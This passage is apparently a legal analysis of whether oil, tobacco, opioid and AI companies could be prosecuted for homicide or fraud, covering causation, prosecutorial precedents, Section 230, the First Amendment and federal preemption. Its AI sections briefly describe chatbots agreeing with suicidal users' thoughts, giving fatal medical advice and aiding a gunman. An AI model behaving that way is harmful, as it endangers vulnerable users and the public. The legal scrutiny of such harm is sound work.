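Jonathan Brightbill, a senior environmental official in the Justice Department during the first Trump administration, told Clark that scientists cannot trace particular emissions to a particular weather event. Chevron and ExxonMobil, the largest private producers, each account for only about 3 percent of industrial emissions since the eighteenth century. If the world has warmed by about 1.2°C, each company's share is roughly 0.04°C.

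A state that accepts contributing causes might still convict, since there is no agreed minimum percentage for a contribution. But jurors would have to believe beyond reasonable doubt that four hundredths of a degree contributed to a particular death, such as that of a woman in a Phoenix apartment. In a large population, a slightly hotter day kills slightly more people, but nobody can identify which deaths the extra heat caused. So trying one company alone brings back the diffuse-death problem, which focusing on a single heat wave had largely removed.

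The companies' sales were also lawful, and governments leased them land, subsidised them and regulated them. Arkush and Braman compare this with driving, which the state licenses and pays for, though a driver who kills someone recklessly is still a criminal. PG&E was likewise a heavily regulated utility when it pleaded guilty to manslaughter. The comparison is fair, but it narrows the case, because the crime in both examples is the way a lawful activity was carried out, which for PG&E meant neglecting its power lines. A prosecutor would have to say what was wrong with the way the companies sold oil, and would probably end up relying on the lies again.

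Others object that energy policy belongs to legislatures. Phil Goldberg, who speaks for a manufacturers' campaign against climate suits, told Clark's news service that the theory was an attempt to achieve "energy policy goals through criminal law". Cho's title more or less accepts that description. Arkush and Braman would answer that lawmakers did not decide freely, because the companies misled them and paid to elect candidates who opposed climate laws. That is a good reason to distrust lawmakers' past inaction, but it doesn't explain why an elected prosecutor in one county should decide instead.

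Legislatures may also block liability. Drugmand (2025, *Trump and Republicans Join Big Oil's All-Out Push*) described the president, members of Congress and Republican attorneys general working to do so. The U.S. Supreme Court was due to hear arguments in October 2026 on whether states can sue oil companies over climate change (Patteson 2026, *Supreme Court case could crimp states' ability to sue oil and gas firms*). That case is civil, and Arkush and Braman found no precedent for a federal law displacing an ordinary homicide statute.

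The hardest objection is that twelve jurors can't weigh heat deaths against the benefits of cheap energy. The companies have argued that restricting fossil fuels would cause greater harm through poverty. Arkush and Braman treat this as a necessity defence, a claim to have chosen the lesser evil, and show that it would almost certainly fail because most states bar it in homicide cases or require an imminent threat. But the companies could still use the same argument to dispute recklessness, because the prosecutor has to prove that the risk was unjustifiable.

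Their better answer is that jurors would not have to decide what energy is worth, only whether the companies should have stopped, cut back gradually or, "at the very least", warned people loudly. Jurors can decide whether a company should have told the truth without putting a value on oil. But the prosecutor must then count only the deaths that telling the truth would have prevented, a smaller number that is much harder to estimate.

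The authors also do not want to shut the industry down or fill prisons with executives. They hope the threat of a homicide charge would push oil companies to accept settlements that change the companies' purpose, as prosecutors tried to do with the opioid maker Purdue Pharma. A prosecutor who brought a charge mainly for leverage would still need a case strong enough to frighten the company's lawyers.

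### The same steps for an AI developer

The Hawaii Tribune-Herald opinion article *When an unnatural heat wave kills, has Big Oil committed murder?* (2025) lists what a prosecutor would need to prove causation in a heat death. A health department must have recorded heat as the cause, scientists must have found that such heat was virtually impossible without climate change, and there must be proof connecting the companies to it. Prosecutors of oil companies could meet the first two requirements but would struggle with the third.

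Prosecutors of AI developers would face almost the opposite situation. A user's conversations usually took place with one company's chatbot, on that company's servers, and the company has the logs, so prosecutors would not have to argue about a 3 percent share. But coroners don't record suicides as caused by chatbots, and researchers have no agreed estimate of how many are. Climate scientists spent decades developing methods for concluding that a heat wave was virtually impossible without warming, but nobody has comparable methods for attributing suicides to chatbots.

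A prosecutor could copy Public Citizen's method and look for a cluster of a type of death whose background rate was close to zero. Suicides would not qualify, but poisonings might if they occurred after a chatbot began recommending a rarely taken combination of drugs, because few of the victims would have died that way without the recommendation.

The argument that a competitor would have sold the same product is weaker for chatbots than for oil, because chatbots differ more. A competitor's chatbot might have referred the same user to a crisis line. If a jury believed that this would have prevented the death, the company's chatbot would be a but-for cause, and the comparison with competitors would help the prosecution. The argument is stronger where the user wanted only information. OpenAI says that ChatGPT's answers to the gunman at Florida State University were available from public sources.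 Another chatbot might have given the same answers.

User choice gives an AI developer more protection than an oil company has. Drivers who burned petrol were using it as intended, while a man who plans a shooting with a chatbot's help is using it in a way the developer forbids. But the argument about deceived people in the case against oil companies applies fully to a chatbot's bad medical advice.

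The case against AI developers is weakest on concealment. Nobody has shown that they publicly denied the findings of decades of internal research, and ChatGPT was released only in November 2022. Florida accuses OpenAI of misrepresenting its product's safety, but that is still an allegation. Evidence comparable to Exxon's storm-proofed platforms would be something like a memo in which executives advised staff to keep their own teenagers off a chatbot that the company was advertising to schools.

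If a prosecutor did find a fraud, however, the borrowed-crime route would work better against an AI developer than against an oil company. The oil companies' lies harmed victims only indirectly, through their effects on voters, regulators and the atmosphere. A company that lied about a chatbot's safety tests might have misled one mother, who could testify that she let her son use it because of what the company said. The prosecutor would still have to prove that the chatbot caused his death. In a state that accepts any misdemeanor as the underlying crime, the prosecutor could use a safety violation instead of fraud, if legislators had made the violation a misdemeanor and it caused the death.

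The short history also protects AI developers less each year, because they keep control of what they sell. Exxon could not recover the carbon from petrol it sold in 1985, but a company that runs a chatbot can change it overnight. Every lawsuit, coroner's letter or internal report therefore gives the company another chance to fix the fault and makes the next death harder to excuse. An AI company's worst decision might also concern one setting in one week, whereas an oil company's worst decisions concerned whole product lines over forty years. Jurors would find the narrower decision easier to judge, and they would not have to decide what the whole technology is worth. A developer that publishes its model for download is closer to the oil company's position.

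Prosecutors of AI companies might also find it easier to meet Cho's wish for an individual defendant. The executives who publicly doubted climate science in the 1990s retired long ago, while Sam Altman ran OpenAI when it released ChatGPT and still runs it. Florida has already named him as a defendant in its civil suit. In a homicide case, the state would have to draw Cho's line from one of Altman's decisions to someone's death, and it has not yet publicly identified that decision.

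## What happened when prosecutors turned to tobacco and opioid companies?

American prosecutors have never charged a tobacco company with homicide, although smoking kills roughly 480,000 Americans a year. They have won convictions against opioid companies, but for fraud, kickbacks and drug trafficking, which do not require proof that anyone died. In the opioid epidemic, they have charged only individuals with homicide, such as doctors whose patients died.

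### The American tobacco inquiry

On 14 April 1994 the heads of seven tobacco companies testified to a congressional committee that they did not believe nicotine was addictive. The general counsel of one of those companies, Brown & Williamson, had called nicotine "an addictive drug" in a 1963 memo. Marty Meehan, a congressman and former prosecutor, sent the Justice Department 111 pages on the crimes he thought the industry had committed. In *Prosecution Memo*, he warned of "massive illness and early death", but the charges he proposed were perjury, fraud, false statements to the government and racketeering.

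Prosecutors gave up on perjury first because it is so hard to prosecute anyone for a "belief", according to Bergman and Zill's *The Criminal Case Against the Tobacco Industry*. Proving that nicotine is addictive would not have been enough, because prosecutors would also have had to prove that each executive privately thought so when he testified.

Federal prosecutors in Brooklyn had already tried a broader approach. They suspected that the Council for Tobacco Research, which the industry presented as an independent scientific body, was a public-relations front, and that the companies' tax-deductible gifts to it might be tax fraud. The investigators were overwhelmed by about a million documents. One of them told Bergman and Zill that they "should have been looking smaller, to prove that specific things are crimes".

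The Justice Department did investigate the narrower question of what Brown & Williamson had told the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about nicotine, with one modest success. According to Frontline's *The Criminal Case*, in January 1998 the department charged DNA Plant Technology, a biotechnology company that had helped Brown & Williamson develop a high-nicotine tobacco plant and illegally exported the seeds to Brazil. The company pleaded guilty to a minor charge and agreed to testify against Brown & Williamson.

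The Justice Department's investigation of tobacco companies never led to a criminal trial. *Justice Reverses* (Cloud, Fairclough and Davis, 1999) gives several reasons. A judge let Brown & Williamson withhold some documents, and Philip Morris scientists who had received immunity told the grand jury little. Several prosecutors also worried about charging the companies with lying to the FDA, because the agency had no authority over tobacco when they made the statements.

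The Justice Department sued the cigarette companies for fraud on 22 September 1999. Its announcement, *United States Sues Cigarette Companies to Recover Federal Health Care Costs* (1999), ends by stating that no criminal investigations of the industry were pending. In five years, prosecutors had not charged any cigarette maker or executive.

The government did much better in its civil suit. In August 2006 Judge Gladys Kessler found that the main cigarette makers had broken the federal racketeering law, and she wrote that for 50 years they had "lied, misrepresented, and deceived the American public" (quoted in California Healthline's *Federal Judge Rules Against Tobacco Companies*). The American Lung Association's *The Gavel that Unraveled the Tobacco Industry* calls the companies "guilty", but this was a civil case, so no one was convicted of a crime.

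The consequences for the tobacco companies were mild. FindLaw's *A Judge Accepts a Claim Paralleling the Mafia and the Tobacco Industry* explains that an appeals court had limited remedies to preventing future violations, so Judge Kessler could not make the companies give up their profits from past fraud. She banned labels such as "light" and "low tar" and ordered the companies to publish corrective statements, which did not run until 2017 and 2018.

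Altria Group, the parent of Philip Morris, asked the Supreme Court in its *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2010) whether a company can intend to defraud when no particular individual in it is shown to have had that intent. The question matters for any large developer, but the Court declined to hear the case and so did not answer it.

### The Dutch complaint

In September 2016 Bénédicte Ficq, a criminal defence lawyer, filed a criminal complaint against the four largest cigarette makers in the Netherlands on behalf of two former smokers and a foundation against youth smoking. She accused the companies of attempted murder or manslaughter, attempted serious assault, and forgery. She argued that cigarettes are "deadly by design". She said the makers tuned them to addict smokers quickly, which restricted smokers' free will, and put ventilation holes in the filters, which made the official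 tests understate how much tar and nicotine people inhaled.

Ficq alleged an attempt, which does not require a death, so she did not have to identify which smokers the companies had killed. She did have to show intent, but Dutch law treats a person as intending a result if he knowingly accepts a considerable chance of it. A company that sells a product it knows to be lethal seems to fit that description fairly well.

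Dutch prosecutors refused in February 2018 to investigate the tobacco industry further. They agreed that smoking is deadly, but according to the Dutch Public Prosecution Service's *No further investigation into the Tobacco Industry* (2018), the harm was not attributable to the manufacturers, as even the attempt charges required. The prosecutors reasoned that everyone who starts smoking knows the dangers and some smokers manage to stop, so the smoker "accepts the considerable chance" of illness. That phrase comes from the Dutch test for a defendant's intent, which the prosecutors applied to the victim.

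The forgery charge failed because, until May 2016, the law required manufacturers to print the results of one particular test on the packet and forbade them to use any other. Regulators also knew about the ventilation holes and had not changed the rules.

In December 2018, the Court of Appeal in The Hague refused Ficq's request to order a prosecution. The court reasoned that cigarettes complied with European rules, "so there is no criminal behavior" (Corder, 2018, *Dutch court refuses to order criminal tobacco investigation*). The judges thought only legislators could take a step as drastic as banning cigarettes. They also held that most of the complainants had no right to bring the complaint, because their interest in a prosecution was too general (Tobacco Control Laws, 2018, *Dutch Youth Smoking Prevention Foundation, van Veen, Breed v. PMI, BAT, JTI*). No further appeal was possible. Lawyers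 in 17 other countries had reportedly been interested in copying the complaint, and a French group filed a narrower one for endangering life (Greenhalgh, 2019, *Criminal cases against the tobacco industry*).

Heavy smoking multiplies the risk of lung cancer so much that a prosecutor could show, for many individual patients, that cigarettes almost certainly caused the disease. The complaint failed because cigarettes were lawful, closely regulated and notoriously dangerous. An AI developer could not use those arguments so easily. So far, few rules on testing chatbots are nearly as detailed as the tobacco rules, and most users do not think of a chatbot as something that might kill them. Both could change, and a developer that followed a detailed safety statute would then have a defence much like the cigarette makers'.

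### Purdue Pharma's two guilty pleas

Purdue Pharma made OxyContin, a powerful opioid painkiller. In May 2007 an affiliate, the Purdue Frederick Company, pleaded guilty to misbranding the drug with intent to defraud or mislead, a felony under federal food and drug law. It admitted that from the mid-1990s to 2001 its staff told doctors that OxyContin was less addictive and less prone to abuse than other painkillers. Purdue's own study had found that an abuser could crush a tablet and draw about 68 percent of the drug into a syringe. In 2001 staff decided not to write up evidence of withdrawal symptoms because it might "add to the current negative press".

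Purdue Frederick and three executives (its president, chief lawyer and former chief medical officer) agreed to pay $634.5 million, according to the US Attorney's Office for the Western District of Virginia's *The Purdue Frederick Company, Inc. and Top Executives Plead Guilty* (2007). The executives pleaded guilty to misdemeanours under the responsible corporate officer doctrine, so the government did not have to prove they knew about the lies. None went to prison. The judge called that a close question, but thought prison inappropriate without proof of knowledge.

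The prosecutor, John Brownlee, said that "scores died as a result of OxyContin abuse". He did not charge anyone with those deaths, and the judge's opinion suggests how such a charge would have fared. Insurers and a woman who had become addicted asked the court to make Purdue compensate them. Purdue answered that each insurer would have to prove that a particular sales representative had misled a particular doctor, that the doctor had relied on the lie, and that he would otherwise have prescribed something cheaper. In *United States of America v. The Purdue Frederick Company, Inc*, Judge Jones listed a series of civil suits in which patients had failed to prove that the misbranding caused their injuries. He refused to order compensation because settling causation would take months if not years. Causation was therefore too hard to establish even after a conviction, when only money was at stake.

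Purdue pleaded guilty again in November 2020, to one conspiracy to defraud the United States and break the food and drug law and two conspiracies to pay illegal kickbacks, all felonies. The Department of Justice's *Opioid Manufacturer Purdue Pharma Sentenced for Fraud and Kickback Conspiracies* dates this conduct from 2007, the year of the first plea, to 2017. Purdue marketed opioids to hundreds of prescribers it had good reason to think were supplying people with no medical need. It misled the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) about its efforts to keep pills off the black market, and used those prescribers' orders to justify making more pills. It also paid doctors to prescribe its drugs, nominally for giving talks.

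Sentencing had to wait for Purdue's bankruptcy. On 28 April 2026 Judge Madeline Cox Arleo imposed a fine of $3.544 billion and a forfeiture of $2 billion. The government will collect $225 million and gave up the rest so that the money could go to the states, local governments, tribes and others that had sued. The sentence cleared the way for a $7.4 billion settlement, which took effect on 1 May. Members of the Sackler family, who owned Purdue, will pay most of it over 15 years.

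Purdue no longer exists. Its factories passed to Knoa Pharma, a new company with a public mission and a board that has no connection to Purdue. Knoa cannot market opioids and has an independent monitor, according to the California Attorney General's office (*Attorney General Bonta Announces $7.4 Billion Purdue Pharma and Sackler Family Opioid*, 2026). It appointed a new chief executive, Michael Goettler, in July (Knoa Pharma, 2026). This is close to what Arkush and Braman want for the oil companies, and prosecutors obtained it without bringing a homicide charge.

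They also obtained it without charging any individual. *OxyContin maker Purdue Pharma set to dissolve* (Mulvihill, 2026) describes about five hours of testimony from bereaved and addicted people, many of whom asked Arleo to reject the deal. She accepted it, but said she had sent street dealers to prison for selling OxyContin, while "those who started the epidemic will not serve a sentence".

### Executives who went to prison

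Prosecutors did better against executives at smaller opioid companies. John Kapoor founded Insys Therapeutics, which sold Subsys, a fentanyl spray that the FDA had approved only for cancer patients who had flares of pain despite taking other opioids. Insys paid doctors to prescribe it, again disguising the payments as speaking fees, and its staff misled insurers about patients' diagnoses. In May 2019 a federal jury in Boston convicted Kapoor and four colleagues of a racketeering conspiracy, and in January 2020 a judge sentenced Kapoor to five and a half years in prison.

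The judge had thrown out the part of the verdict that treated the executives as drug traffickers, finding too little evidence that they meant doctors to prescribe Subsys to people who did not need it. An appeals court restored it in 2021, holding that jurors could infer that intent from how the company had chosen and paid its doctors. A prosecutor would need the same kind of inference to prove what an AI company's executives intended from its business records.

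Rochester Drug Cooperative, a wholesaler in New York State, sold oxycodone and fentanyl to pharmacies that its own compliance staff had flagged as suspicious. In 2019 federal prosecutors charged it with conspiring to distribute drugs illegally, conspiring to defraud the DEA and failing to report suspicious orders. The company entered a deferred prosecution agreement and paid $20 million. In 2022 a jury convicted its former chief executive, Laurence Doud, of both conspiracies, and he was sentenced to 27 months in prison.

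Doud's case is probably the closest of these to an AI company that ignores its own warnings about particular accounts. But Congress had made it a crime to supply opioids for anything but a medical purpose, and no general law forbids answering a dangerous person's questions. The same drug law has been applied to an online business. Law360's *2 Ex-Telehealth Execs Sentenced For $100M Adderall Scheme* reports that in 2026 a judge sentenced the founder of a telehealth company to six years for a $100 million scheme to distribute the stimulant Adderall. Her crime was supplying the pills online, regardless of what happened to the people who took them.

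Larger distributors and pharmacies have mostly faced civil claims. CVS, for example, agreed in October 2026 to pay $315 million over its opioid prescriptions, according to PBS News' *CVS agrees to pay $315 million to settle Justice Department case* (2026).

### Deaths with names

Dr Hsiu-Ying Tseng ran a clinic east of Los Angeles and prescribed opioids and sedatives freely, often after very brief examinations. Coroners and police repeatedly called to tell her that a patient had died, but she kept prescribing the same way. In 2015 a jury convicted her of second-degree murder for the deaths of three men in their twenties, and a judge sentenced her to 30 years to life.

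Those calls made it murder, since they showed that she knew she was endangering lives. Prosecutors told the jury that at least nine of her patients had died in under three years, but they charged only three of the deaths. In others, the patient had obtained drugs from a second doctor or might have committed suicide. Prosecutors left out the deaths that had a competing explanation, even though the case involved only one doctor and they had a written prescription and a toxicology report for each patient. Nearly every suicide among chatbot users also has a competing explanation.

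Prosecutors still bring such cases. In November 2026 a nurse practitioner in Alaska was sentenced to 26 years after admitting that her illegal prescriptions had caused three patients' fatal overdoses, according to Alaska Native News' *Former Advanced Nurse Practitioner Sentenced to 26 Years for Illegally Prescribing Opioids* (2026).

Barry Cadden's case was closer to mass harm by a company. He ran the New England Compounding Center, a Massachusetts pharmacy that shipped mould-contaminated steroid injections to clinics across the country in 2012. More than 750 people fell ill, many with a rare fungal meningitis, and more than 60 died. As in the Spanish oil case, hardly anyone caught the disease without the product, so investigators could identify the victims.

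Federal prosecutors charged Cadden with racketeering and included 25 alleged second-degree murders among the underlying acts. In March 2017 the jury rejected all the murder allegations but convicted him of racketeering, mail fraud and shipping misbranded drugs, on evidence that included false claims about the pharmacy's testing and cleanliness. He is serving 14 and a half years. Michigan later charged him with 11 murders. In 2024 he pleaded no contest to 11 counts of involuntary manslaughter and received 10 to 15 years, to run alongside the federal sentence.

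Cadden's jurors believed that he had lied about safety and sold contaminated drugs, but they did not find that he had committed murder. This suggests that a prosecutor pursuing an AI developer should seek manslaughter at most, and only where the deaths stand out from background deaths as clearly as these did.

### Why prosecutors charge the lie

To convict Purdue of homicide, a prosecutor would have to prove that a doctor believed the company's lie and wrote a prescription, that the patient became addicted or passed the pills on, and that a named person died as a result. The case would fail if any of these steps could not be proved. People who died often had several drugs in their blood, which was the situation in *Burrage*, where the government lost. A prosecutor who charges misbranding has to prove the lie but not what followed from it.

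Fraud penalties are also larger. PG&E's fine for 84 manslaughters was only $3.5 million. Fines and forfeitures for fraud can be based on the money a company made, so Purdue's penalty for deceit and kickbacks was nominally more than a thousand times as large, although most of it will never reach the Treasury.

Fraud, however, requires prosecutors to prove an intention to deceive, which is a more demanding mental state than the recklessness that is enough for manslaughter. The tobacco and opioid companies were vulnerable to these charges because they lied. A developer that recklessly released a dangerous model but was frank about the danger would not have committed fraud, however many people died.

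### Which of these crimes fit an AI developer?

Making false statements to the federal government is the easiest charge to imagine against an AI developer, since prosecutors have already charged Cruise with it. Federal law punishes anyone who knowingly lies to an agency about something that matters to its work, even if the agency was not fooled. As the tobacco inquiry showed, if no agency has authority over the subject, a defence lawyer will argue that the lie was legally irrelevant. This charge will therefore become more useful as governments require developers to report test results and incidents.

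Wire fraud covers lies to customers, provided the aim was to get their money or property. Suppose a company sold subscriptions to parents by advertising that its chatbot had passed a suicide-safety test when it had failed. In *Kousisis v. United States* (2025) the Supreme Court held that a material lie that induces someone to pay can be fraud even if the seller did not intend to cause a financial loss, so it would not matter if the chatbot was otherwise worth the price. But most people who use chatbots pay nothing, and a prosecutor would struggle to say what property the company had taken from them. The company also would not have deceived the victims of a gunman who used the chatbot.

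A fraud case against an AI developer may be strongest when the victims are investors. They put in large sums, they ask questions in writing, and a failed safety test that might delay a release plainly matters to them. In January 2022, the jury in the fraud trial of Elizabeth Holmes, who founded the blood-testing company Theranos, convicted her on four counts concerning investors. It acquitted her on all four counts concerning patients, although the patients had received unreliable test results. She was sentenced to more than 11 years in prison.

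Misbranding would be the most dangerous charge for individual executives, because they can be convicted without knowing of the violation, as Purdue's were. It applies only to food, drugs, medical devices and a few other products, so it probably doesn't cover a general chatbot. A chatbot that its maker promoted as a treatment for depression might well count as a medical device, and the company's chief executive would then be in roughly the same position as the supermarket president in *Park*. Kickback charges would be a poor fit unless a developer paid doctors to use its medical assistant at public expense.

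Whatever the charge, the wording of the company's statement is likely to decide the case. Prosecutors would have the same difficulty with "We believe our model is safe" as they had with "I believe nicotine is not addictive", whereas "The model passed this test in March" is either true or false. Altria's unanswered question would also arise if the marketing staff wrote the statement in good faith and the engineers who knew better never saw it, since perhaps nobody at the company intended to deceive anyone.

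### Is fraud the right name for it?

Alexis Pluis, whose son died in 2014, told the court at Purdue's sentencing: "We still deserve justice. And this isn't it." Her objection applies to the charges as well as the money. Purdue was convicted of deceiving the DEA and paying off doctors, and on paper the victim of the main conspiracy was the United States. Judge Arleo seemed to agree, and Fox Business' *Purdue Pharma sentenced to $5.5B in opioid criminal case* (2026) reports that she spoke of the "inadequacy of what the law can offer". Under a principle criminal lawyers usually call fair labelling, the name of an offence should match the wrong. By that standard, "conspiracy to violate the Anti-Kickback Statute" is a strange description of Purdue's part in an epidemic linked to more than 900,000 deaths.

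The same principle can also count against a manslaughter conviction, which means that the defendant killed someone. If a prosecutor cannot prove who the victim was, a conviction for lying more accurately records what the court knows. Officials have tended to mention the deaths in press releases instead. Brownlee did so in 2007, and in 2026 the acting attorney general, Todd Blanche, spoke of "countless lives". The company had no chance to contest either statement at a trial.

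Sentencing offers a better way to account for diffuse deaths. A federal judge can consider uncharged harm if the defendant more likely than not caused it, and she does not have to identify which of 14,280 people would have lived. The sentence still cannot exceed the maximum for the fraud, and the judge might choose not to consider the uncharged harm. In 2007, Judge Jones wrote that the potential damage from Purdue's misbranding was "substantial", but he did not send any of the three executives to prison.

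## Do speech, internet and federal law protect AI developers?

An AI company charged with manslaughter could also argue that the state has no power to prosecute it, whatever its documents show. In the United States, its lawyers would probably raise three such defences: Section 230, a 1996 federal law that protects websites from liability for what their users post; the First Amendment, which protects free speech; and federal preemption, the rule that valid federal law overrides conflicting state law. None clearly blocks a state homicide charge today. The First Amendment comes closest, mainly where a chatbot gave a user information without urging him to act on it.

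Section 230 and the First Amendment matter only where words caused the harm. Neither would help a developer much if its AI agent shut down a hospital's computers or its driverless car hit a pedestrian.

### Section 230

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that came from "another information content provider". If a man posts a threat on Facebook, he is responsible for it and Meta is not.

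Section 230 does not limit federal criminal law, but it has no general exception for state criminal law, and it forbids liability under any state law that is "inconsistent with this section". Homicide is mostly a state crime, so the federal exception does little to help homicide prosecutors. In 2016, California prosecutors charged Carl Ferrer, the chief executive of Backpage, with pimping, but a judge dismissed the charges under Section 230. Another judge dismissed a second set of pimping charges in 2017. In 2018 Congress allowed some state prosecutions over sex trafficking and prostitution, but it added no similar exception for homicide.

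A state prosecutor would therefore want to show that a chatbot's answer is the company's own content. The statute's definition helps, because it covers anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information, and the model composes the answer to the user's question. Chris Cox, a former congressman who co-wrote Section 230, agrees that it would not protect the company behind a chatbot, according to Brown's *Does Section 230 Protect AI*. Companies may reply that a chatbot only remixes what other people wrote. An article in the Daily Journal counters with the law professor Eugene Volokh's point that people also speak by rearranging words they have come across, and this does not excuse them from libel.

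Another law professor, Eric Goldman, has suggested that courts might treat the model and the user as co-creators, a status with no clear precedent (Reason). A company could use that argument when a user had tricked its model into breaking its rules. But the definition seems to cover a company that is only partly responsible for an answer.

Courts have had few chances to decide whether Section 230 protects AI developers, because as of April 2026 no AI company had seriously relied on it in a case about AI-generated text, according to Tran's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?* (2026). When a radio host sued OpenAI because ChatGPT had falsely linked him to embezzlement, the company won on ordinary defamation law instead. Tran thinks companies avoid the Section 230 argument because losing it would be so damaging.

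The nearest rulings concern social media. In 2024 a federal court in California held that X did not lose its protection by using AI to moderate posts, according to Crowell & Moring. In March 2026, in *Bouck v. Meta*, a federal judge let a suit proceed on the theory that Meta's AI tools had made Meta a creator of unlawful advertisements. A court could easily reconcile the two rulings, since Meta's tools, like a chatbot, produced new words, while X's software sorted other people's. But *Bouck* does not bind other courts, and the judge only assumed that the plaintiffs' allegations were true, as Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) points out.

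Section 230 would help a developer most if its chatbot had quoted someone else's web page. Even then, a prosecutor could charge the company over its product's design. Crowell & Moring's *In Massachusetts, Section 230 Does Not Immunize Meta From Claims* describes how Massachusetts's claims that Instagram's features harm children survived a Section 230 defence.

### The First Amendment

Hilary Robinson, a law professor at Northeastern University, says AI companies seem to benefit from both protections, avoiding a publisher's liability while claiming a speaker's rights (Northeastern Global News' *Can an AI chatbot be held liable in cases of death?*). The two are hard to combine because a company relying on Section 230 has to say the words are somebody else's, while the simplest free-speech defence is that they are its own. The company can partly avoid this contradiction by relying on its users'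 right to receive information.

The Constitution protects even speech that advocates violence, unless the speaker means to produce imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed. The Supreme Court set that test in *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), when it reversed the conviction of a Ku Klux Klan leader. A chatbot's message to a gunman minutes before an attack might meet the requirements of imminence and likelihood. But nobody at the company would have intended the attack, so a prosecutor would have a weak case for incitement.

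The First Amendment does not protect speech that is part of a crime, such as a robber's demand for money. The Massachusetts court in *Carter* relied on this rule to reject the defendant's free-speech argument. Minnesota's Supreme Court drew a narrower line in 2014 when it ruled on William Melchert-Dinkel, a nurse who posed online as a suicidal young woman and urged strangers to kill themselves. The court struck down the parts of the state's law that banned "advising" or "encouraging" suicide, but kept the ban on assisting it. A chatbot that slightly raised the suicide rate by agreeing with users' gloomy thoughts would be closer to encouraging suicide than assisting it, so the conversations most likely to cause diffuse deaths are also among those with the best claim to protection.

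Two cases about books show how much intent matters when speech takes the form of instructions. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), a contract killer had used a manual called *Hit Man* to murder three people. A federal appeals court let the families sue, but the publisher had accepted, for the purposes of the case, that it intended to help criminals. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people who relied on an encyclopedia of mushrooms ate a poisonous one and needed liver transplants. Another appeals court held that the publisher was not liable for the book's mistakes. A developer whose chatbot gave fatally wrong medical advice would cite *Winter*. A prosecutor would answer that the chatbot, unlike an encyclopedia written for all readers, was responding to one person's question about his own body.

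Courts have also not settled whether a chatbot's output is speech. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, after her 14-year-old son Sewell Setzer killed himself. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, refused to dismiss most of the case. She was not prepared to treat the chatbot's output as speech at that stage, because the company had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM are speech". She did accept that the company could assert its users' First Amendment rights. Rinkerman's *Allegedly Injurious Chatbot Output In Civil And Criminal Contexts* (2026) adds that Conway let the app count as a product for product liability purposes and found that the defendants owed a duty of care.

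Judge Conway decided only whether the allegations, if true, would support a claim, so Tran goes too far in reading her ruling as having settled that the app was defective. In July 2025 she refused to allow an immediate appeal, and in January 2026 the parties told the court that they had agreed to settle, so no higher court has reviewed her reasoning.

Later cases have not settled the matter. In July 2026 a Delaware judge postponed ruling on the novel legal questions in activist Robby Starbuck's suit over statements by Google's AI until the facts were clearer (Claims Journal, 2026). OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss a suit over the Florida State University shooting, arguing that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). A victim's widow replied that the First Amendment does not protect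 the company's conduct (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

If courts decide that chatbots produce speech, a prosecutor would argue that the crime was releasing a product without safeguards, whatever words it used. The company would answer that the missing safeguard was a refusal to say certain things, so a conviction would punish it for what its chatbot said. Ramsden and Loring note that courts have long been wary of duties that would make companies suppress lawful but troubling speech. The company's objection is strong if its fault was that the chatbot told a student when the campus was busiest. It is much weaker if the company's software had flagged a user as suicidal and the chatbot still did not mention a crisis line.

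### Federal preemption

As of the end of November 2026, Congress had not passed any law overriding state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that for a year the main attempts had come from the executive branch. A December 2025 executive order told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also cut off some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" AI laws. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a proposed statement that federal law implicitly overrides laws like Colorado's AI Act where the two conflict. Colorado had already replaced that act in May, before any court ruled on challenges from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI.

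None of these moves changes homicide law. A manslaughter statute is not an AI law, and a president cannot repeal a state statute by instructing federal officials.

Congress could protect developers further. In March 2026 the White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recommended a national standard that would let states enforce "laws of general applicability" against AI developers. It also recommended forbidding states to "penalize AI developers for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models". A manslaughter charge over the Florida shooting would fall under both provisions. The company would call the charge a penalty for the gunman's crime, while the prosecutor would say it punished the company's own recklessness, as Michigan punished the Crumbley parents for theirs. The ban would not help a developer whose chatbot had encouraged a suicide or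 given fatal medical advice, because no third party would have broken the law.

The leading bill is narrower. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. It would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers over transparency, outside audits and incident reporting where these concern catastrophic risks. States could still enforce generally applicable laws that do not target AI developers (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). The sponsors say they are aiming at the safety statutes of California, New York and Illinois (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026).

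A catastrophic risk under the bill involves death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. The 280 extra suicides in the hypothetical chatbot case would not qualify because they are scattered over a year. The bill also gives licensed auditors immunity from lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they have assessed, unless they commit wilful misconduct. Its section on state law gives developers no comparable immunity.

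None of the AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). On 19 November Trahan proposed that the bill leave more protective state laws in force. Democrats take control of the House in January, so the next version will probably give states more room to legislate.

If Congress passed a detailed AI safety law that didn't mention homicide, a developer could argue that the law implicitly barred state homicide charges. Employers have made this argument about federal workplace safety law. In *People v. Hegedus* (1989), a worker had died of carbon monoxide poisoning in a company van, and Michigan's highest court held that federal safety law did not bar a manslaughter charge against his supervisor. The Supreme Court of Illinois ruled similarly that year in a case about executives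 whose workers had fallen ill. A state homicide charge would probably survive a federal AI law too, unless Congress clearly said otherwise.

### Fair notice

Due process requires a criminal law to give ordinary people fair warning of what it forbids. In *McBoyle v. United States* (1931), the Supreme Court reversed the conviction of a man who had transported a stolen aeroplane, because the statute covered motor vehicles and most people would not have thought of an aeroplane as one. An AI developer could similarly argue that a century-old manslaughter statute does not give fair warning that it applies to deaths involving chatbots.

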